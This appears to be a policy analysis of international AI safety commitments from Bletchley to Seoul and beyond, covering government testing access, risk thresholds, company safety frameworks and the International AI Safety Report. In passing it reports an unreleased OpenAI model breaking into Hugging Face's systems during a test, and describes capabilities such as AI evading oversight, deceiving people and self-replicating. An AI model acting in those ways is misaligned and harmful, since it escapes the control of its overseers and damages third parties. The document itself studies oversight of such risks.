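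The order is voluntary. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), likewise finds that the order places no formal obligations on developers, but considers it a notable change for an administration that had mostly tried to remove constraints on AI companies.

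Outsiders know little about how the reviews work. The administration finalised its testing framework in August, but an official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, CBS reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The US civilian testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has meanwhile grown weaker. In November 2026 an Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. According to another copy, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there had also been told to report informally to a White House office. At Bletchley Park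 the United States had planned to share test results with other countries where it was safe. It may still share them privately, but outsiders can't tell while the centre publishes nothing.

### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (renamed in 2025) until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that Politico first reported the request on 24 September and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. By then the institute had already missed at least one model, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had limited to a set of American organisations.

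The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their models back from British testers. Officials wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official gave Politico a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

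The June order may have made such a clash likely. It offers the American government a period of access before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", and a foreign testing body could easily be one of them. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

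The request was more awkward because on 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. British testers can use a public model like anyone else, but they can no longer warn the developer before release.

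The administration then reversed its decision, and developers could again share models with the British before release, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. It was probably longer, since Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared.

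Under the testing statement, probably no one broke the Bletchley agreement. The governments had claimed a role in testing models developed in their own countries, and American officials were insisting on that role. The participants had also qualified their cooperation with phrases such as "as appropriate". The British summary promised testing by "partnerships with AI Safety Institutes", so releasing a model without it would be harder to excuse. But American testing might satisfy even the summary, because it does not specify which state must lead.

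The dispute also showed that the institute depends on foreign governments as well as the goodwill of companies. The companies themselves had been slow in 2024, but in 2026 a foreign government asked them to stop, and at least one appears to have complied.

### Contract, law or goodwill

| Access | Basis | Most recent position |
|---|---|---|
| British tests before release | goodwill, with some memoranda | restored in October 2026 |
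| American duty to report safety tests | law | ended in January 2025 |
| American centre's tests before release | signed agreements with five companies | older agreements renegotiated |
| American review under the June 2026 order | voluntary framework | finalised in August 2026, unpublished in September |

Britain's AI Security Institute does have some written arrangements, such as the expanded research memorandum it announced with Google DeepMind. A memorandum can settle practical matters such as confidentiality, but it gives the institute no power over a company that changes its mind. The EU's AI Act goes further by giving the European Commission legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models.

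Voluntary cooperation has produced real work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but this is the government's own count, taken from the annual report of the department that runs the institute. They also report that several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation software. Their shared use of Inspect is perhaps the closest thing to the "shared methodologies on testing" that the Bletchley governments planned to work towards.

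A tester that relies on voluntary access also has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after news of the restored access, sets out plans for working with industry on technical standards and says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". That may be sensible for a research body with no regulatory powers, but it also means that a company that refuses access risks little except bad publicity.

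Private auditors may take over some of the testing. In late September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as self-regulation. Auditors a company hires are external to it, but they are not the "state-led" testers that Britain announced in 2023.

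### What the Seoul ministers set out to do

The Seoul ministers took up the harder problem of deciding how much risk is too much. Testing can show what a model is able to do, but someone still has to set the limit, and a risk threshold sets it in advance.

The ministers named two groups of dangerous capabilities, in the text reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources:

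- The ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors, such as terrorists, in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons.
- The ability or tendency to evade human oversight. The examples are getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and copying or adapting itself without human permission.

They did not name cyberattacks, the risk that led to much of the American activity in 2026.

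To turn such a list into thresholds, governments would first have to define each capability precisely enough to measure. To test whether a model can "meaningfully assist" someone, for instance, testers could give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each gets with a harmless version of a weapons task. Governments would then have to agree how large a difference counts as severe, and how to allow for safeguards such as a model's refusal to answer. A threshold for evading oversight is even harder to set, because a model may be capable of deception but rarely attempt it. The ministers accounted for this by referring to both "capability" and "propensity", which testers would have to measure separately.

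A threshold also needs a consequence, such as requiring a developer that crosses it to add safeguards, delay the release or stop training. The ministers made no plan to agree on how a government would respond.

The British government again announced more than the text contains. Its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers only hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, which they could have done without any country adopting them. The magazine Computer Weekly used the headline "27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk", although its *AI Seoul Summit* also observed that the statement "lacked specificity".

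The greatest omission was that the ministers put no one in charge of the proposals. They planned to work broadly with "the private sector, civil society and academia". But they named no lead country, chair or secretariat, so no particular official would have to explain why if the proposals failed to appear. They also allocated no money.

### What happened before Paris

In the summer of 2024, the OECD held a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI. It asked, among other things, whether the amount of computing power used to train a model was an adequate guide to its risk, and what other kinds of threshold might be useful. A consultation can improve a proposal but cannot choose a threshold for governments, and the Seoul ministers had not asked the OECD to draft one.

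Other work focused on the thresholds that companies were setting for themselves. In November 2024 the British institute and GovAI held a conference in San Francisco on companies' safety frameworks. The conference was useful preparation for the company pledges, which were also due by the Paris summit. It may also have drawn attention away from the governments' own task of agreeing on thresholds, since a developer can set thresholds for its own models without agreement among 27 countries.

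Politics did not help governments keep these promises. Sunak called a general election on the day the ministers adopted their statement, and his government, which had co-chaired the summit, lost office in July. The Biden administration left office in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. France, which hosted that summit, had made safety only one part of one work stream.

There is no public sign that the ministers' group gave the Paris summit any joint proposals. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no new date for producing them. The Seoul commitment therefore failed, even though it called only for proposals to consider and a short discussion paper in the ministers' name would have met it. Because Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, any threshold in it would also have lacked the support of the two governments with the most experience of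 testing frontier models.

By December 2026 governments had several kinds of thresholds, but none that fulfilled the Seoul plan. The EU presumes, across all 27 member states, that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. This is a rough way to choose which models need extra rules, because the amount of computation used in training does not reliably indicate how dangerous a model is.

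The American threshold comes closer to measuring capabilities, because the NSA runs benchmarks to decide which models the June order covers. But those benchmarks are classified, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Other governments cannot adopt a threshold they are not allowed to see. The United States could share it with close allies, but that would still exclude most of the countries whose ministers endorsed the Seoul statement.

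### Does an owner with staff and money explain the difference?

One explanation for the two outcomes is that a commitment survives when an organisation with staff and money is responsible for it. The cases fit this quite well, since only the testing plan had such an organisation behind it. Britain launched its institute in the same text that set out the testing plan, and the institute had funding, technical experts and a first milestone. When companies were slow in 2024, its staff could keep asking. When the White House intervened in 2026, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, a former sherpa for the Seoul summit, had a specific loss of access to complain about.

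The Seoul ministerial statement provides a better test because it covered both the risk thresholds and a final scientific report on AI safety. The same governments endorsed both on the same day, and both were due before the Paris summit. The report, which appeared in January 2025, had a chair, a team of writers and British government support, while the thresholds had none of these. Several other possible causes, including the changes of government and France's different priorities, affected both, so they don't explain the difference in outcome.

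The report could describe disagreements between experts and still be published. Governments setting a common threshold would have had to resolve theirs, and the result might have restricted their own companies. Testing also needs much less agreement than thresholds do, because a test can go ahead with only one willing government and one willing company.

Companies also had more to gain from government testing than from shared risk thresholds. When a government tests a developer's model, the developer gets free expert help and can tell customers that outsiders have looked for dangers. At Bletchley Park, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic welcomed the new British institute. A shared threshold could one day delay a developer's most valuable product.

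The explanation may also have cause and effect the wrong way round. Sunak's government had funded the taskforce before the summit, so the testing statement partly described work that Britain already intended to do. Governments tend to give staff and money to projects they care about, so the institute's budget may be a sign of political will as much as a separate reason for success. This limits how much credit the summit deserves for testing, although the summit probably helped the institute get meetings and models that an ordinary government department would have struggled to obtain.

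Commitments can stall or lapse even with an institution or a law behind them, and an owner can keep one going only while its own government wants it to. The OECD has a permanent staff and a budget, but its involvement did not produce a threshold. The American testing centre had a government owner and signed agreements, but it stopped publishing after the administration changed its priorities. Biden's reporting duty had the force of law and lasted little more than a year.

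The evidence supports the narrower claim that having an organisation with staff and money behind a commitment makes it much more likely to survive if the organisation can do most of the work without waiting for other governments to agree. A British institute can build tests and negotiate with companies on its own. An organisation producing shared thresholds would also need a mandate from governments to draft them, access to test results that are now partly secret, and a deadline for ministers to accept or reject the draft. The Seoul ministers supplied only the deadline, and it applied to an ambition rather than a firm commitment.

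## The safety commitments companies made at Seoul

Governments never agreed on shared risk thresholds, but companies had already promised to set their own. On 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers adopted their statement in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit in February 2025. The companies also committed, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

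Most of the signatories have published a framework. The promise to halt has been less successful because some of the largest developers have since rewritten their versions of it.

### Who signed

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the 16 original signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. The other three are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China.

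Four more companies joined later: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. The UK government added names to its official list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, are not among the 20.

### What the eight paragraphs require

The commitments set out three "outcomes" in eight numbered paragraphs. The companies are to manage risks effectively (paragraphs I to V), be accountable for doing so (paragraph VI) and be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments (paragraphs VII and VIII).

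| Paragraph | What the companies promised | Limit on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment | before and during training only "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close models come to them | each company sets its own |
| III | Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards | each company chooses its own |
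| IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it | the company assesses the remaining risk |
| V | Keep investing in their ability to do all of this | no amount |
| VI | Follow paragraphs I to V, and assign people and resources to the work | only "sufficient" resources |
| VII | Tell the public how they are carrying out paragraphs I to VI | exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive information |
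| VIII | Explain how outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it | "if at all" |

Paragraphs II to IV describe a sequence of steps. Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It has to define this risk threshold in advance, explain how it chose it and give examples of situations that would cross it. It then tests its model. If the model could give such help, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and estimates the remaining risk. It may continue if that risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

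A dangerous capability therefore doesn't trigger a halt by itself. The company would have to conclude that its own safeguards were inadequate, and no outsider has the power to decide that for it. Companies also have a lot of freedom in defining a threshold. They can base it on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people will use the model, or "other relevant risk factors". They should take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate". The main constraint is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the threshold.

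Paragraph VII lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, as a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard might, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Under the second exception, the company weighs the public's interest against its own and makes the final decision. Companies should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, again "as appropriate", but the public can't easily check whether they have.

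The signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices, none of which has a deadline. The practices include red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find their weaknesses), protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, helping users recognise AI-generated images and audio, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

The hosts and some experts paid most attention to the promise to halt. The UK government made it a main point of its press release and noted that companies from China and the UAE had also made the promise. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, singled it out for praise, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2024).

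### Who has published a framework

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, keeps a list of the companies' safety policies. It introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it has some interest in their success, but this matters little for a simple count of them.

Three of the frameworks are older than the commitments. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, according to METR, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December. Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024, four days before the commitments were announced. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records twelve frameworks by the month after the Paris summit, and METR still counted twelve in its update of 9 December 2025.

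METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gave this breakdown at the end of 2025:

- **Published a framework:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- **Published no framework:** 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.
- **Published something else:** IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on devices such as phones.

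Ten of the original 16 companies had therefore done what they promised, along with two of the four that joined later. The deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish, but those that missed it showed little sign of catching up, since the total did not change between March and December 2025. Some of the six original companies that missed it may have published a framework in 2026, at least ten months late, especially as laws in the EU and California now require one from certain developers.

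None of the three Chinese signatories has a framework. Their participation was one of the main attractions of the Seoul pledges, but a year and a half later they had not published any thresholds.

The duty to publish falls on every company named in the text, and all of them knew roughly how advanced their models were when they signed. Some of the missing companies may have the excuse that the commitments apply only to frontier models, so a company whose models are well behind the best has nothing to halt. But METR has written a sample framework for developers that have not reached the frontier, which a smaller company could have adapted.

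### How the frameworks differ

The twelve frameworks have a common outline. According to METR, the companies describe how they will evaluate models for severe risks, protect them from theft, add safeguards before deployment and hold themselves to account. The details vary widely, even between the two companies that started first. The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February 2026 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025.

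| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| Safeguards | the company's own plans, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | required before deployment at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" |
| Who decides | the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
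| Role of the board | told of decisions, and must approve some | a board committee oversees decisions |

The two companies use similar thresholds for biological weapons. Both are concerned about a model that gives significant help to someone with only basic technical training. OpenAI adds a fixed baseline for comparison, the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed baseline, a company could argue that its new model adds little danger because last year's models already offer the same help.

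The thresholds for automated AI research are further apart. Anthropic's applies when a model could produce two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. But OpenAI promises a stricter response. At the Critical level it promises to stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic promises stronger security, closer monitoring and more external review.

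The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, yet two months later the company restricted Mythos Preview because of that risk. A company can evidently act on a risk that its framework does not cover, but it has then made no public promise about when it would act.

The companies also differ in how they show that safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's staff prepare a report on how a severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. Anthropic used to list the controls it would require at each level of capability. It now considers such lists too rigid for future models and asks instead for a "strong argument" that a catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. This approach can adapt to new evidence, whereas a list may turn out to contain the wrong controls, but a list is easier for outsiders to check because someone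 has to judge whether an argument is strong.

Nobody outside either company can veto a decision. Anthropic allows some independent scrutiny through its "Risk Reports", which it plans to publish every three to six months. If a report covers a model that passes the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must see the fuller version. This limits the secrecy that paragraph VII of the commitments allows, although the company's leaders or trustees decide whether the omissions are important enough to require a review.

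### OpenAI's limits, before and after 2025

Under its first framework, OpenAI applied safeguards to each model and then rated the remaining risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company said it would deploy only models rated medium or below, and continue to develop only those rated high or below.

The 2025 version replaced these ratings with two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may now deploy a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. In April 2025 the company had not yet worked out those safeguards, so its instruction for each Critical capability was to "halt further development" until it had.

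Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously refused to go above medium. This comparison overstates the change, because the old ratings measured the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels measure capability before them. Under the old rules, OpenAI could also have released a very capable model if safeguards had brought its rating down to medium. OpenAI did drop its stated ceiling on the remaining risk. Outsiders will find it harder to check whether safeguards reduce risk "sufficiently" than whether the remaining risk is "medium", although the old ratings also depended on the company's judgement.

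OpenAI also added a section allowing it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release would raise the level of risk in the world and limit how much its own precautions could achieve. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

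### What happened when a model reached the Critical level

OpenAI had to apply its promise in the summer of 2026. In July, during a test, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a different model, Astra.

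On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter access to the most advanced cyber functions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

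This was a real slowdown by a leading developer, which said it was costly. But the framework was only part of the reason. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part, and OpenAI might have paused to repair its security even without a written threshold.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its own instruction to halt. After the two weeks, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, knowing that Astra might be Critical. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".

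OpenAI can reasonably argue that the duty to halt never applied in full. The duty covered models that had reached the Critical level, and lasted only until the company had specified suitable safeguards. By the time OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating, it had described the safeguards, tested them and judged them sufficient.

The Seoul text is easier to satisfy. It forbids development or deployment only if a company cannot keep the risks below its thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it could. OpenAI therefore probably kept its Seoul promise, although it did not finish the new rules first, as it had planned. The commitments give outsiders who distrust OpenAI's assessment of the safeguards no way to overrule it.

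### Anthropic's February 2026 policy

Anthropic made a larger change to its wording. Its earlier policy promised that if a model passed a certain level of capability, the company would apply stricter safeguards. In the notes to its October 2024 version, Anthropic described this as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The promise did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic credits the promise with pushing it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025.

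*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as the most significant update so far. This version separates measures that Anthropic plans to carry out whatever its competitors do from recommendations for the whole industry. The company believes these recommendations would keep catastrophic risks low, but says it "cannot commit to following" them on its own.

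A promise to delay survives in two situations, set out in an appendix to Anthropic's policy:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay its own highly capable models until it at least matches their precautions.

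In the case between these two, Anthropic has a close competitor with weak safety measures and makes no promise to delay. This is probably the most likely case, given how many companies are building frontier models, and also the one in which the old promise would have hurt Anthropic the most.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the new policy in its announcement. The first was that it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

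Anthropic's other reasons are that governments had moved slowly on safety and become more interested in competitiveness, and that some of the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for a single developer to implement. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

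The collective-action argument behind all of this is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". According to Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

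The argument has some force, but it assumes that Anthropic is safer than whoever would overtake it and that a pause would not persuade anyone else to slow down. Anthropic notes in its own announcement that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one, which is evidence against the second assumption. But publishing a document is much easier than stopping work, so rivals who copied the framework might still not copy a pause.

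Anthropic considered keeping its old promise in name by setting easy requirements for the higher levels, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. Critics can accept that the company was candid and still object to the result. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. The new policy has been easy to revise. Anthropic had issued four more versions by 8 July 2026, less than five months after introducing it.

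### Google DeepMind and Meta

Critics also accuse companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI of retreating. In July 2026, reviewers for a Future of Life Institute safety index concluded that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds. The panel called the changes "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

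The seven reviewers relied mostly on public documents and a survey of the companies. Several of them have argued for years that advanced AI is very dangerous, and the institute campaigns for strong action against it. They may be right, but their verdict is weaker evidence than the wording of a framework. The verdict also covers quite different changes. Anthropic made a general promise conditional on what its competitors do, whereas OpenAI kept an instruction to halt and added an exception. The changes at Google DeepMind and Meta also need to be considered separately. Meta's probably came in 2026, because at the end of 2025 METR listed framework updates only from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

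### Does weakening a halt promise break the Seoul commitments?

Under the commitments, the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve in the future", given "the evolving state of the science". A company that changes its approach has to explain the change and its reasons publicly. The dispute is about whether the promise to halt, in paragraph IV, is one of the approaches that may evolve.

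Someone who thinks Anthropic broke its word could argue from the ordinary meaning of "approach". A company's choice of tests and its way of defining a threshold are approaches to managing risk, while the halt is the last resort when those methods have failed. The halt clause is also the only place in the eight paragraphs where the signatories "commit" not to do something. They made no exception for competition, although they all knew in May 2024 that they had rivals and that regulation was uncertain.

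The stated ground for change supports this reading, since the companies expected their approaches to evolve as the science did. Anthropic gave a scientific reason for its change, that it is hard to tell whether a model has passed a threshold. But that uncertainty would justify better tests or more cautious thresholds. It does not explain making the duty to delay depend on how careful a competitor is, a change that rests on competition and politics.

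If a public explanation is always enough, a company could remove its promise to halt on the day before it would have applied. The promise would then bind companies only while it didn't require them to halt, which is surely less than the British government meant when it announced that they had "committed to not develop or deploy" models with unmanageable risks.

The defence relies on the words in brackets, where the UK government's text defines an approach by pointing to paragraphs I to VIII. The promise to halt is in paragraph IV, so it is part of the approach. The drafters could have left that paragraph out of the list or made the halt part of an outcome. As written, only the three outcomes are fixed, and the relevant one requires companies to "effectively identify, assess and manage risks" without mentioning a halt.

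Anthropic also followed the procedure. It published the new policy on the day it took effect, explained its reasons at length and kept a record of earlier versions. A defender can further argue that the change manages risk better than a rigid promise to stop would, if stopping handed the lead to a more reckless developer. That argument is only as sound as Anthropic's assumptions about its rivals, but the defence doesn't depend on it.

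The defence's reading of the wording is stronger. The reference to all eight paragraphs is hard to reconcile with the opposing reading, and the phrase about science reads more like the reason for the clause than a test that every change must pass. Rewriting the halt promise therefore probably did not breach the Seoul text, but it did retreat from what the hosts had told the public. The Bletchley testing statement similarly contained less than the British summary of it. OpenAI's revision is even easier to defend because it kept the halt and ruled out any adjustment that would meaningfully increase overall risk.

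On either reading, the clause still requires a company that weakens its framework to do so openly and give reasons. Anthropic met this requirement in substance, but its announcement did not mention the Seoul commitments, so readers had to notice for themselves that an international pledge was involved. The same requirement applies to any changes Google DeepMind and Meta make.

A company's conduct could also break the commitments even if its revised policy does not. Anthropic's new policy covers a case in which the company finds that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because other developers' systems pose that risk anyway. If that argument played a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve the risk report, and the company would have to explain how its safeguards compare with those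 of its competitors. This process would be fairly open, but Anthropic would still have to argue that it was "effectively" managing a risk it had just described as high. Going ahead would therefore be much harder to reconcile with what it signed at Seoul than the change of wording in February 2026.

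## The International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes

The International AI Safety Report and the international network of AI safety institutes both began in secondary texts: the report in a chair's statement at Bletchley Park, and the network in a statement of intent that ten countries and the EU annexed to the Seoul Declaration. Both have continued after the governments that launched them left office. They are probably the most durable institutions the summits have produced, but it is much less clear what governments have done differently because of them.

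### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 edition

Few summit commitments have been as complete as the one to write the report. *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK government's chair's statement from the last day of the Bletchley Park summit, records that the countries present agreed to support an independent report on frontier AI. The British government had already chosen its chair, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in the field. The government promised to provide a secretariat and to publish the report before the next summit. The report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

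The statement lists 29 countries and the EU, which is every original endorser of the Bletchley Declaration plus Mexico. The list therefore includes China, which was missing from the testing statement issued the same day. Britain took on nearly all the work of the report, and the other governments that agreed to it only had to nominate someone to an advisory panel.

| Date | Publication | Summit |
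|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul |
| 29 January 2025 | First full report | Paris |
| 15 October 2025 | First "key update", on capabilities | none |
| 25 November 2025 | Second "key update", on safeguards | none |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full report | New Delhi |

Each main edition came out before its summit, with only one small delay. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the project's rules, scheduled the first full report for the last quarter of 2024, and Bengio's team finished it four weeks into 2025.

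The two key updates were added to the original plan. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report could no longer keep up with the field. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl are the lead writers of the second full report, which includes an example of this pace. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A minister relying on the previous edition would have had an estimate about a third of the correct figure.

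The 2026 edition is also narrower than the 2025 edition. It drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable models, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Bengio explained in his foreword that evidence about these risks is especially uncertain, which makes a careful review of it more valuable, and that a narrower report would complement the new UN scientific panel on AI.

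### Who writes it, who pays and who has the last word

The chair appoints the more than 30 people who write the report. Outside specialists comment on early chapters. The writers then send a combined draft to the advisory panel of government nominees, a set of senior academics, and reviewers from companies and civil society. For the 2026 edition, the company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept.

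Under the 2024 rules, if the government nominees disagree, the chair and the secretariat first look for wording that everyone can accept. If they find none, the chair decides. Panel members who still object after seeing a nearly final version can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

Much of the disagreement seems to end before that stage. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, said in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* that Ireland had objected to earlier drafts because they said too little about human rights, and that the team dealt with this in later versions. Susan Leavy, an Irish specialist in AI ethics, joined the core writing group.

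The Irish case makes one British claim about the first full report seem too strong. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Government nominees plainly did influence the content, since that is the point of having them read drafts, but they did not control it.

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This takes longer and lets any government resist a sentence it dislikes, but governments can hardly dispute a finding they have approved. Bengio's arrangement is quicker and allows blunter writing, but no government has accepted the findings as its own. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

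Britain commissioned the report, pays for much of the work, owns the copyright and supplies most of the secretariat. According to a UK government contract notice, the department responsible for technology also hired Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, to deliver the 2025–26 edition. It used a direct award, so no other institute competed for the contract. The choice is understandable because Bengio was already the report's chair, but the arrangement gives one government and one institute a very large part in a report that is meant to be international.

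### The American withdrawal

The United States backed the first full report and was still on the advisory panel in July 2025, when the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list named a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce as the US nominee. In November, the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) still listed 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD as panel members. The February 2026 edition lists 29 countries, with only the United States missing.

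Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain why. The administration may have disliked the findings, or it may have been withdrawing from international bodies in general, as it had from the World Health Organization that January.

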